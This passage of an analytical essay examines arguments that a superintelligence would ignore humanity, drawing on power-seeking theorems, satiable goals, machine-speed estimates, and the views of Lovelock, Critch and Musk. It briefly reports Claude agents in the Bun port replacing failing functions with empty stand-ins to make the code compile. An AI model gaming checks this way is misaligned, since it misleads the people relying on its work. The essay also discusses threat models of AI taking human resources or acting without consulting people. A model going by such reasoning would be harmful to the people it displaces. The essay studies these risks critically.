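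Benson-Tilsen and Soares then consider a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that replaces the resources it uses and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. They prove that every best plan takes resources from the region where people live if the machine is indifferent to that region, a cheap lunch is available there, and the resources gained would let the machine do better elsewhere than it could with none from that region. The result still holds if the machine cares about the region a little, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

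Their paper illustrates this with a toy universe made of bits. The machine can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently scrambles the bit, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose the machine's own region reads 0000 and the humans live in a region that reads 0110, as they prefer. If the machine leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the humans' four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and end up with four 1s.

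Suppose the machine values the humans' region slightly, counting each 1 there as a tenth of a point. Burning everything still gives it 4 points, while leaving the region untouched gives it 2.2. If it values 1s in both regions equally, its best plan is to burn three of the six 0s and flip the other three, which leaves no 0s and destroys the pattern 0110. The humans lose what they had in every case, because the machine never valued that particular pattern.

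Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this model to answer people who expect machines to leave humanity alone or to treat it well. The physicist Frank Tipler had claimed, like the IEET essayist, that resources are too abundant for machines to bother with ours. In the model, abundance elsewhere isn't enough to protect our resources, because the machine can take from both places. Anyone who says that it would "ignore humans" has to argue that taking the resources where humans live would use up more than the machine gained. Others had argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree, but only for as long as the machine gets more by trading than by taking. They think this is reasonable to assume if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

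The model leaves out a good deal. The machine in it has all the relevant information, finds the best plan without effort, and stands outside the world it acts on. The regions of that world affect each other only through the machine's resources. The paper therefore shows what a machine would do if it found a way, but not when a machine of limited ability would start to behave like this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. For other readers, the model is mainly useful for showing which assumption they would have to reject to disagree with that argument.

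### Whether most goals include the ones that training produces

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), asked how many goals would lead a machine to behave like this. Suppose a machine can go left, where an operator switches it off, or right, where it stays on and can reach any one of three outcomes. Counting shutdown, there are four outcomes, and each gets a different score. If the same four scores are assigned in every possible order, the highest is on the right in three-quarters of the orders, and in those cases a machine that maximises its score goes right. With a thousand outcomes on the right, it would go right in 1,000 cases out of 1,001. They proved results of this kind for a wide class of simple environments, defining power roughly as how well a machine could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals.

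Critics doubt that this tells us much about real systems. The counting, unlike training, gives every order equal weight. A developer who rewards a system for shutting down when asked is trying to get one of the goals in the remaining quarter, and if the developer succeeds, the other three-quarters don't matter. Turner later warned against using a theorem about optimal behaviour to predict what trained systems will do. In 2022, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to machines that don't choose the best option, as long as someone can redirect them towards many different outcomes. Their results don't show which outcomes training will direct them towards.

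The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AIs would disempower humanity. One gap is that a machine that goes right at the fork keeps its options open without taking anything from anyone.

J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list more directly in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would be biased towards preserving its desires, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), found some truth in the claim that power is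 useful for most goals. He thought the claim might be of little use for predicting what agents do, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He expected it to be more useful for predicting what agents do when they have a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, the case Bostrom had in mind.

These objections are more useful to people who expect a superintelligence to be helpful than to people who expect it to ignore us. If training can control a machine's goals well enough to stop it from seeking resources, it can probably also make the machine care about people, and then the disinterest step fails. The prediction that it will ignore us assumes that the machine has its own projects, in which people don't count. The relevant question is then whether those projects would go better with more energy and matter, not whether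 most possible goals would. Gallow's random desires might not favour resources, but a machine trying to prove theorems could prove more of them with more energy and matter.

### Goals that run out

A machine's goal might be limited. For example, a superintelligence whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis would apparently have no use for a solar system after it had finished the proof.

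Bostrom considers an even smaller goal, making 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine could use extra resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, then check again in case it had made a mistake. Each check would be worth much less than the one before, but a machine with nothing better to do would keep checking as long as it gave up nothing it valued. The theorem prover could recheck its proof in the same way.

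Yudkowsky and Soares extend this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, and answer "Probably not." A diver who runs short of air will fight to reach the surface, but someone on dry land doesn't hoard oxygen, because the preference for oxygen can be fully satisfied. A preference for making the world better may have no limit, in which case a person with both preferences always has more to do, even after satisfying the first. They expect an AI to have a great many goals, and one that it can't fully satisfy is enough to give it a use for everything that is left. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend more energy on making sure the car was red and on building defences so nobody could ever paint it blue.

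The reasoning is sound for a machine that adds up its preferences and always chooses the highest total. But the leftover preference may be very weak. If a machine would gain only slightly more certainty about the colour of a car from the farmland, a slight reluctance to disturb people could be enough to stop it. A machine with more preferences is also more likely to have an insatiable one, but more likely to have one about people too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that wanted to keep people around would probably still be bad for them, since it might not want them to live as they would choose.

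Some researchers have instead tried to design machines that stop at "good enough". In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested such a rule, under which an agent accepts any plan that passes a set threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure that it would be safe, because building a second machine that doesn't stop would easily pass the threshold. A machine could also actively prefer modesty. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, but treats it as a rare exception. People who expect superintelligences to ignore them would need a reason to think that superintelligences will be like this one.

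Even a machine that could be fully satisfied might do a lot of damage first. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that such a machine might want a whole solar system or galaxy before it was content, and might see people as rivals for those resources or as the likely builders of a rival machine. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems and had nothing to fear, it would still begin its work on Earth.

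## Estimates of how fast a machine could think, 2014 to 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that, like von Baer's quick observer and Vinge's prisoner, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

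Bostrom then imagines that a friend of the 10,000-fold mind drops a teacup. To the fast mind, the cup seems to take several hours to fall, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A one-metre fall would actually seem to take about 75 minutes.) The scene gives little support to the disinterest step. The friend barely seems to move, but the fast mind still watches him and orders him a new cup, because Bostrom has given it the concerns of a person.

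Speed is one of three kinds of superintelligence in the book. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, explains the difference between speed and collective superintelligence with the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The speed step depends on serial speed, the pace of a single line of thought, so a group's total output is little evidence for it.

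### Ten million clock ticks

Most of the very large speedup factors come from comparing components. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and the comparison usually uses 100. A computer chip runs at about a billion cycles a second. Dividing a billion by 100 gives ten million, the same advantage that *Superintelligence 5* reports from Bostrom's chapter. According to the same chapter, digital components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons, because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at a little over 100 metres per second and light travels at 300 million.

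These ratios are roughly right for the components, but the speed of a thought also depends on how many ticks the machine needs for it. Suppose a machine imitates a brain in steps, with a hundred steps for each second of human thinking. If it needs one tick per step, it thinks ten million times faster than a person. On the same chip, it thinks 10,000 times faster if it needs a thousand ticks per step, and ten times faster if it needs a million.

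Language models need many ticks to write each token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, a model passes numbers through dozens of layers of calculation, and each layer depends on the result of the one before. In the usual design, the model also has to finish one token before starting the next. A model that wrote 100 tokens per second on chips that tick a billion times per second would take ten million ticks per token, which equals the full speed ratio between chips and neurons.

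That limit isn't permanent, because much of the time goes to fetching the model's numbers from memory, and engineers can shorten this with better hardware. But anyone who claims that a machine could think ten million times faster than a brain is assuming that it could do in one clock cycle what a brain does between one firing of a neuron and the next, and the clock rate is no evidence for that.

### What a fixed supply of power buys

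Chip designers can't simply raise the clock rate, because the chip would overheat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage, and faster switching generally needs a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in step with the clock rate, a chip that runs twice as fast uses eight times the power. The same power would run eight chips at the old speed, which together would do four times as much work as the fast one. Clock rates have therefore risen only slowly since the mid-2000s, and designers have used most of their extra transistors to do more things at once.

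The laws of physics allow far more computation per watt than today's chips achieve. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of systems that measure themselves, puts this minimum at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. By the paper's calculation, 20 watts could rewrite one bit for every synapse at most 7 million to 70 million times per second. If each second of human thinking takes a hundred rewrites per synapse, the same 20 watts would allow a speedup of 70,000 to 700,000 times. A speedup of ten million times would take 300 to 3,000 watts. These figures are best cases, since nobody knows how to build a mind that runs anywhere near the minimum energy, and a synapse probably does more than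 store one bit.

A less generous assumption is that the machine uses as much energy per thought as a brain does. Its power use would then rise in proportion to its speed, to 200 watts at ten times human speed, 200 kilowatts at 10,000 times, and 200 megawatts at ten million times. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight gives about 20 megawatts per square kilometre of solar panels, so the fastest of these machines would need ten square kilometres of panels.

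The same 200 megawatts could instead run ten million minds at human speed. If energy per thought stayed constant, both arrangements would do the same amount of thinking, and the single fast mind wouldn't have to coordinate with others. *Superintelligence 5* gives this as a reason to think that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do. But if each thought takes more energy at higher speed, as each computation does in today's chips, the slower minds do more with the same power on any job they can divide up. A machine with a limited power supply would then have reason to save its highest speeds for problems it can't divide, and to do everything else at a pace closer to ours.

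### How slow people would seem

Writers use such different speedup factors that no single description of the machine's point of view fits them all. The scientist James Lovelock used 10,000, for example, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses ten million. The table adds a factor of ten for comparison. Each entry in the last three columns is the clock time multiplied by the factor.

| Event | Clock time | 10 times faster | 10,000 times faster | 10 million times faster |
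|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person speaks a sentence | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 14 hours | 1 year and 7 months |
| A calendar year passes | 1 year | 10 years | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| A signal crosses the Earth in optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A signal reaches the Moon | 1.28 seconds | 13 seconds | 3 hours 33 minutes | 148 days |

The entries show how much thinking the machine could do in the meantime, not how long the wait would feel.

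At ten times human speed, talking to a person would be tedious but possible, with a pause that felt several seconds long after each word. At 10,000 times, it would be like writing to someone who answers overnight. At ten million times, each sentence would seem to take longer than it took in the days of sail to send a letter from London to Calcutta and get a reply. The directors of the East India Company governed much of India by such letters, and they stayed interested in it despite the delay because they had money there.

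### Ten bits per second

A speedup factor also requires an estimate of human speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from most of a century and concluded that people act, perceive and think at about ten bits per second (one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question).

The paper's first example is a typist who copies 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits per second. Perception alone is about as slow, so slow fingers don't explain the rate. In blindfold speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement out of about 2⁶⁵ takes 65 bits, so the player took in nearly 12 bits per second.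 Other activities in the paper's survey range from about five bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

The two biologists find this baffling, because the senses take in about a billion bits per second and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten. They attribute much of the gap to people's inability to pursue more than one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A machine wouldn't have to have this limit, so part of its advantage might come from following a thousand trains of thought at once, each at a modest speed.

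Ten bits per second is more useful as an estimate of how much people can tell a machine, or learn from one, in a given time than as a speed of thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. For a typist, which key they press counts, but how hard they press it doesn't. By this measure, a judge who thinks about a case for a week and then says "guilty" has produced one bit. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes the figures as broad-brush and notes that Zheng and Meister expected them to upset many people.

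A direct connection between brains and computers probably wouldn't let people exchange information with computers much faster. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to create a high-bandwidth link that would let people keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with the computer at about ten bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

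They expect machines to reach "kilobits/s", at least a hundred times the human rate. They base this on computing power doubling every two years, but that is growth in total work and need not raise serial speed. They also write that once machines do all the driving, engineers can rebuild the roads for faster minds, and people will have to keep off them "just as snails should avoid the highways". This comparison weakens the safety step in their argument, because drivers have no interest in snails, yet a snail on a motorway is in danger because it is too slow to get out of the way.

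### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, took 11 days to translate more than half a million lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The code was for Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs that Jarred Sumner created. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

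The job took about a thirty-third of the time Sumner expected, mainly because so many agents worked on it day and night. If all 64 agents ran for the whole 11 days, they worked for about 17,000 hours between them, while three engineers working 2,000 hours each would have worked for 6,000. On these figures, an agent did about a third as much of the job per hour as Sumner would expect from an engineer. If only 16 agents were running on average, each was about 1.4 times as productive per hour as an engineer.

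The hourly figure is low partly because the agents spent much of their effort checking one another. To fix the 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler had found, for example, they worked in groups of four. One agent in each group wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it, and one applied the corrections.

The project's token counts also give a rough idea of how fast each agent wrote. The agents produced 690 million tokens before Sumner merged the new code. Averaged over 64 agents and 11 days, that is about 11 tokens per second each. That rate would be about 500 words per minute in English prose, though the agents mostly wrote code. Zheng and Meister give 160 words per minute as a comfortable speed for a narrator, and adults read silently at about 250. So each agent wrote about three times as fast as a person speaks and twice as fast as a person reads.

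The average includes time agents spent waiting, so they must have written faster than this when they were writing. An agent that waited nine-tenths of the time would have written at around 110 tokens per second, about thirty times as fast as the narrator. At that speed, a five-second sentence would be like two and a half minutes of listening. Thirty times is still far below the thousands or millions in the speed step.

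The agents also took in 5.9 billion tokens of new input, more than eight times as much as they wrote. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once, but it usually has to write one token at a time. A system's speedup factor can therefore be much higher for reading than for writing.

The job was also unusually easy to divide. There were 1,448 separate files to translate, whereas someone trying to think of a new theory has no such list. Dozens of agents could work side by side, using about a million automatic checks to find out quickly whether their translations were right. Willison (2026), commenting on the project, calls Bun's existing tests a crucial enabling factor. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the new version as well as the old one.

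Sumner read the agents' output throughout and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents told to make the code compile were replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

### What happens between messages

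A language model that people consult on demand doesn't think continuously. While someone reads an answer and decides what to type next, nothing is running for that conversation, and the computers are usually working on other people's requests. The model therefore doesn't spend the interval waiting for a slow human. Whether the next message arrives after ten seconds or ten days, the model processes the text of the conversation and writes a reply.

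Agents that work in loops come closer to continuous thought, but each reviewing agent in the Bun project started afresh and saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it. The 11 days were made up of many short lines of thought, and no single mind was present throughout. Future systems may well run without interruption for years, but that would be a design choice, which the comparison with trees takes for granted.

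### The machine has to wait too

Nearly everything a machine might want to do outside its own thoughts depends on processes that would seem as slow to it as people do. If it ignored everything slow, it would also have to ignore the factory that makes its replacement parts. Making an advanced computer chip takes about three months from blank wafer to finished product, which would seem like 2,500 years to a mind 10,000 times faster than ours and 2.5 million years to a mind ten million times faster. To the second mind, bacteria that double every twenty minutes would seem to double every 380 years.

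Amdahl's law gives the effect of faster thinking on a whole project. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and the machine does that part *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose that a project takes people ten months, nine of thinking and one of waiting for a factory. At ten times human speed, the machine finishes in just under two months. At 10,000 times, it finishes in a month and 39 minutes, and at ten million times, in a month and about two seconds. The last thousandfold increase in speed therefore saves less than 40 minutes. At the highest speed, the machine could do more than 800,000 years' worth of human thinking during the month at the factory. If it had nothing else to think about, running more slowly would save power and barely delay the project.

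Even the Bun project, which produced only code, had to wait for hardware. Sumner had left the rented computer's disk on a low speed setting, and one slow file search could freeze reading and writing for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Laboratory work can be slower still. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says the experiments grew harder over time. Early on, a simple measurement with a few wires was enough for a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable result might require stacking graphene and boron nitride in layers, placing wires on them precisely, and removing the base without damaging any surface. A fast mind might plan that very quickly, but someone or something would still have to assemble the layers.

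People who expect machines to take off quickly reply that a clever enough machine would look for ways round these delays. It could replace some experiments with calculations or build faster tools, as the AI in Yudkowsky's example does with its molecular machinery. Bostrom also suggests that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very small, since small things can move and change direction more quickly, or by living in a virtual world. These methods would shorten the waiting, perhaps greatly. But until the machine had its new tools, it could hardly ignore humans, because it would depend on slower tools and on the people who run the laboratories and factories.

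### Watching something slow is cheap

People keep track of slow processes without watching them constantly. A glaciologist, for example, drives stakes into the ice and comes back the next year. Computers handle typing in a similar way. A one-gigahertz chip goes through a hundred million cycles between two keystrokes of Zheng and Meister's typist. It spends that time on other work or in a low-power state until the next keystroke triggers a signal that makes it respond, so the typist doesn't lose any letters, however fast the chip is.

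A fast mind could pause in the same way, and it would lose nothing by pausing unless something else kept going in the meantime. A rival as fast as the fastest mind in the table could do 19 months of thinking during a five-second pause. If it had such a rival, the machine could leave a copy of itself to listen while it kept thinking. If both use as much energy per thought as a brain, a copy running at human speed would need 20 watts, a ten-millionth of what the fast original uses. The copy would hear people at their normal pace and could alert the original if they said anything important.

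Keeping track of everybody might also be easier than it sounds. Eight billion people at ten bits per second produce 80 gigabits per second, the capacity of 800 home internet connections at 100 megabits per second each. That leaves out the much larger task of extracting those bits from cameras, microphones and keyboards. Still, the quantity of human activity alone probably wouldn't deter a superintelligence from keeping track of it.

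None of this gives the machine a reason to watch people. If its goals gave it no use for them, it wouldn't devote even 20 watts to them. Its goals would explain that neglect, and it would neglect people just as much if it thought at our speed. A machine that had a use for people, or a reason to worry about what they might do, could keep track of them at any speedup factor in the table.

Speed can still make things worse for people in one way, because a machine with some slight regard for them may act without waiting for their answer. Suppose it is deciding whether to ask them before it diverts a river. At 10,000 times human speed, a five-second answer would delay the decision by about 14 hours of the machine's own time, and a month-long public consultation would delay it by more than 800 years. If the delay sets back the machine's goals at all, slight regard may not be enough to make it wait.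 The people downstream would then learn about the decision after the machine had made it.

### Light delay and compact minds

Some writers expect fast minds to stay in one place because signals would take too long to reach anywhere else. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an essay from H+ Magazine, calculates the delays for minds a million times faster than ours. A message to the other side of the Earth and back would seem to take three days, and a reply from a spacecraft ten light-years away would seem to take 20 million years, which the essay calls "just ridiculous". It concludes that such minds would find it hard to hold a society together across space.

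Two of the essay's figures are too high. It gives two months for a message to the Moon and back, but the correct figure is about one month. For a computer on the far side of the Earth's orbit, it gives 2,169 years, but light makes the round trip in about 33 minutes, which would be 63 years at a millionfold speedup. The essay expresses doubt that a single political community could live with response times of two thousand years. A delay of 63 years is still long, but many states have lasted longer.

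Light delay limits the size of a single mind more strictly. Suppose its parts have to exchange signals within a tenth of a second of its own time, about the length of von Baer's shortest human moment. At ten times human speed, light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the mind could cover a large country. At 10,000 times, light travels three kilometres, and at ten million times only three metres, so the mind would have to fit into a room. If it also used as much energy per thought as a brain, that room would give off 200 megawatts of heat.

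The machine may still act far from home. It can send out a spacecraft that builds things without asking for instructions, and if it doesn't want to live through the delay, it can pause or run more slowly until the results arrive. A mind that expects to exist for a very long time may also be willing to wait that long, because a result need not lose value just because the mind has many thoughts while waiting for it. If there are many such minds, a single one that wants to expand can start filling the galaxy, whatever the others prefer.

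The argument also conflicts with one of the two usual defences of the safety step. Schmidhuber and Svedic think people would be safe because the machines would go to space. If light delay keeps fast minds close together, they have less reason to leave Earth, where they start. Only the thinking parts of the room-sized mind would have to be compact, because its electricity could come by cable. The ten square kilometres of solar panels could be anywhere nearby, including on land that people were using.

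## The comparison of humans with plants and trees, 2015 to 2026

The IEET essayist pictured people as slightly faster trees and concluded that the machines would leave them alone. Other writers drew different conclusions from much the same picture. James Lovelock, the independent scientist best known for the Gaia hypothesis, expected machines to keep people roughly as gardeners keep plants. Andrew Critch thought machines might take people apart for their materials. Elon Musk thought the machines would get bored, and cited this as a reason for brain implants. Zeljko Svedic, whose machine leaves for the Arctic and then the stars, agreed with the IEET essayist about the outcome, but his argument didn't depend on speed.

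| Who | The machine's advantage | What else has to be true | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svedic, 2015 | No figure | The machine needs different places and materials from people | It goes away and leaves people alone |
| Lovelock, 2019 | Thinks 10,000 times faster | The machines need living things to keep the Earth cool | They keep the peace, at least at first |
| Critch, 2022 | Thinks 10 million times faster | The machines can use human bodies and have little regard for humans | Humanity could die out in many different ways |
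| Musk, 2024 | Sends terabits per second, against less than one bit | The machine loses patience with slow talkers | People need a faster connection to it |

Swapping the speed figures would not change the conclusions. Lovelock's machines would still need a cool planet if they thought ten million times faster than people, and a human body would contain the same carbon if Critch's machines thought only 10,000 times faster. Whether each argument holds depends almost entirely on the third column.

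### A machine that wants different places

Svedic, who doesn't claim to be an AI researcher, had published his essay, *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*, by 27 May 2015, when World of Weird Things replied to it. He argues that species mostly conflict because they need the same resources or because one of them behaves in ways that harm its own survival. He expects neither cause to apply to a superintelligence, because it would be more rational than people and would need different things. It could use polar cold to cool computers, a vacuum to make electronics, and strong, constant sunlight to power solar panels. Because it would never die, a journey of a few hundred years to a nearby star would be no hardship.

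No place on Earth has everything on this list. Much of the Arctic gets no sun for part of the winter, and computers are hard to cool in the Sahara. Space offers both sunlight and a vacuum, but a machine there can lose heat only by radiation, so a big computer needs big radiators. A superintelligence might solve these problems and leave, but it would start out in data centres on Earth, drawing on the same electricity grids as everyone else.

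Jason Koebler, a journalist at Motherboard, sent the essay to several people who had written about the subject. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Svedic had dismissed this example because the Earth is probably a poor place to make paperclips, but Yudkowsky thought such a machine would use the Earth as well as everywhere else. James Barrat, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, came to a similar conclusion.

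Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thought superintelligence was probably mathematically impossible. He complained to Koebler of a "speed fetish" among people who take the idea seriously, since computing quickly only helps if a machine has something worth computing. Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘robotics/AI’ category* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Koebler called a peaceful parting a nice thought but unlikely.

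World of Weird Things summarizes Svedic's view as treating people like gnats that the machine can ignore while it pursues its plans. People ignore gnats most of the time, but they destroy the gnats' habitat when they drain a marsh to use the land. Svedic's argument therefore has to show that the machine will never want the places where humans live, and his list of attractive places elsewhere doesn't show that.

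### Lovelock's garden

Lovelock published *Novacene* in July 2019, the month he turned 100. *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene* (Fisk, 2019) reprints an extract. Lovelock predicts new beings that he calls cyborgs, although he expects them to have designed and built themselves from today's AI systems. In theory they could think a million times faster than people, but he considers 10,000 times more practical. He says people also think and act about 10,000 times faster than plants, so a cyborg watching us would feel much as we do when we watch a garden grow.

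Lovelock's figures are not quite consistent. He says in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that signals travel about 10,000 times more slowly along nerves than along copper wire. The true ratio is well over a million, which is closer to his theoretical figure than to his practical one. He also writes that a flight to Australia would feel like 3,000 years to a cyborg. At 10,000 times human speed, a 24-hour flight would feel like 27 years. It would feel like 3,000 years only at about a million times human speed.

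At Lovelock's practical figure of 10,000, people would look much livelier than trees. Someone walking down the street would seem to move about as fast as the tip of the minute hand on a small clock. The ratio does fit a seedling that takes three hours to bend towards a window, which is about 10,000 times longer than a person takes to turn their head. But a mind would have to be nearly 90 million times faster than ours for a walker to look as slow as an oak that grows half a metre a year, and even Critch doesn't suggest a ratio that high.

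Lovelock accepts the speed step in a moderate form but rejects the disinterest step outright. When someone asked him how a cyborg could be interested in a life form with a 10,000th of its speed, he asked why, in that case, people go to Kew Gardens, the botanic garden in London. He gave a similar answer in Powell (2019), *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, about parents who take their children to an arboretum. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, suggests that cyborg scientists may exhibit collections of live humans. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* notes that people might end up as pets and playthings.

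Lovelock's main reason for expecting peace, though, is that he thinks the cyborgs will need living things. The Gaia hypothesis holds that life on Earth regulates the climate in its own favour. Plants on land and in the sea take carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock argues that without them the planet would be on its way to becoming as hot as Venus, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. Appleyard, a journalist who helped him finish the book, repeats his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. Lovelock puts the upper limit for both organic and electronic life on this planet at about 50°C, so the cyborgs would have to help keep the Earth below that. He expects them to find that organic life is the way to do it.

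In Lovelock's account, plants and algae cool the planet. He admitted to Powell that people are currently warming it, and he thought there were too many of them. When BBC Science Focus asked why the cyborgs would need humans, he began with the plants that capture sunlight, then said that the human contribution had more to do with intelligence than metabolism. Intelligence is a strange thing to offer beings he expected to be thousands of times more intelligent than we are. If he is right about the climate, a sensible machine has a good reason to protect forests and plankton, and it might want to protect them from people.

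Lovelock writes that the cyborgs will depend on us and the rest of the organic world "initially at least". He told BBC Science Focus that mirrors to reflect sunlight would be well within their abilities. A machine that could cool the planet this way would have less use for plants as well as for humans. In the extract that Fisk reprints, the cyborgs come to manage the planet's chemistry for their own benefit, since oxygen is a nuisance to them and there is far too much water. He writes that organic life will probably die in the end, and imagines that the cyborgs will grieve for humans no more than we mourn our ancestor species.

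He gives no dates for the friendly stage. If it lasted a century, the cyborgs, thinking at the speed he assumes, would have the equivalent of a million years to find a substitute for whatever they needed from us. The Economist's headline says that cyborgs will save humanity, which is true only of the friendly stage.

### Critch's railway platform

In a 2022 post, Critch described a way to explain the risks of AI without telling a story. He had been explaining them for about twelve years, and people kept asking him for one plausible account of how AI could go wrong. When he gave one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster and felt safe again until he gave another. So he began his explanation by showing them a video of people on a railway platform, slowed down so much that hardly anyone seems to move for thirty seconds.

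He then asked them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than people do, for a whole year. People would be standing around all that time, almost as still as plants or rocks, and the machines could take them apart for biofuel or carbon after building the equipment to do it. Critch points out that human civilisation doesn't show much regard for plants, wildlife or insects.

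Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, roughly half of whom also saw the video. He reported that all of them seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and that those who had seen the video seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of their own examples of how things could go wrong. This is weak evidence about whether the comparison persuades people, because Critch judged the reactions himself, didn't say how he chose who would see the video, and gave no figures for how long anyone spent thinking. It is not evidence about machines, since a misleading comparison can also make people thoughtful.

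Readers of the post raised that worry among others. One calculated that the film slows the scene 26 times, since the artist had apparently shot it at 1,300 frames per second for playback at 50. One of the agents in the Bun project might have been writing at close to that speedup, but Critch wanted people to imagine a speedup of ten million, which is roughly 385,000 times greater. Viewers already see statues when the scene is slowed 26 times, so they have no way to picture the rest. Several readers thought ten million was implausible anyway, though one of them found a factor of a hundred quite plausible and thought the argument mostly survived at that speed.

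Another reader argued that faster thinking doesn't produce faster action. Suppose an AI takes over a military drone that normally waits for a human operator before firing. The AI removes that delay, but the drone still flies only as fast as its motors allow. Moving a hundred times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

Critch's defenders answered that a fast machine could get a great deal done at human pace by talking. It could hold thousands of conversations at once and give each person its full attention. It could also earn money at a thousand jobs and hire people for physical work. Another reply was that if waiting for people slows a machine down, machines that find ways to do without people will outcompete those that wait. That seems right, and it makes the slow physical world a poor long-term protection, though it could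 still protect people well for years.

One reader objected that there are easier sources of carbon than human bodies, an objection that also applies to Yudkowsky's line about atoms. The reader added that people ought to interest a superintelligence because they are the only beings so far that could have created one. But as with Schmidhuber's rivals and partners, such interest isn't necessarily friendly.

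### Musk's tree

In 2019, Musk told an audience in Shanghai that a computer would hear human speech as slow wheezing, like whale sounds, and that talking to a human would be like talking to a tree. According to Gilbert's *Elon Musk says humans communicate so slowly with computers*, he put the human rate at a few hundred bits per second, or generously a few thousand. By August 2024 he had lowered it to less than one bit per second. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says that a machine able to communicate at terabits per second would get bored waiting for someone to produce a few words. He still compared people with trees after lowering his estimate several hundredfold, so the comparison can't depend much on the estimate.

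Musk reaches the new figure by averaging over a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, and he reasons that nobody communicates that many tokens in a day. A token carries several bits, so his conclusion doesn't quite follow, but his figure is close. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at six characters a word and one bit per character, produces 96,000 bits, or slightly more than one per second. That average includes the hours when the person is asleep or alone. Someone talking to a machine communicates about ten times faster, at Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second.

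Terabits per second measure how much data a connection can carry, not how fast anything at the other end thinks. A large internet exchange handles terabits every second and doesn't get bored. Musk can infer from bandwidth that a machine would be bored by slow human communication only if the machine minds waiting and has nothing else to do while it waits.

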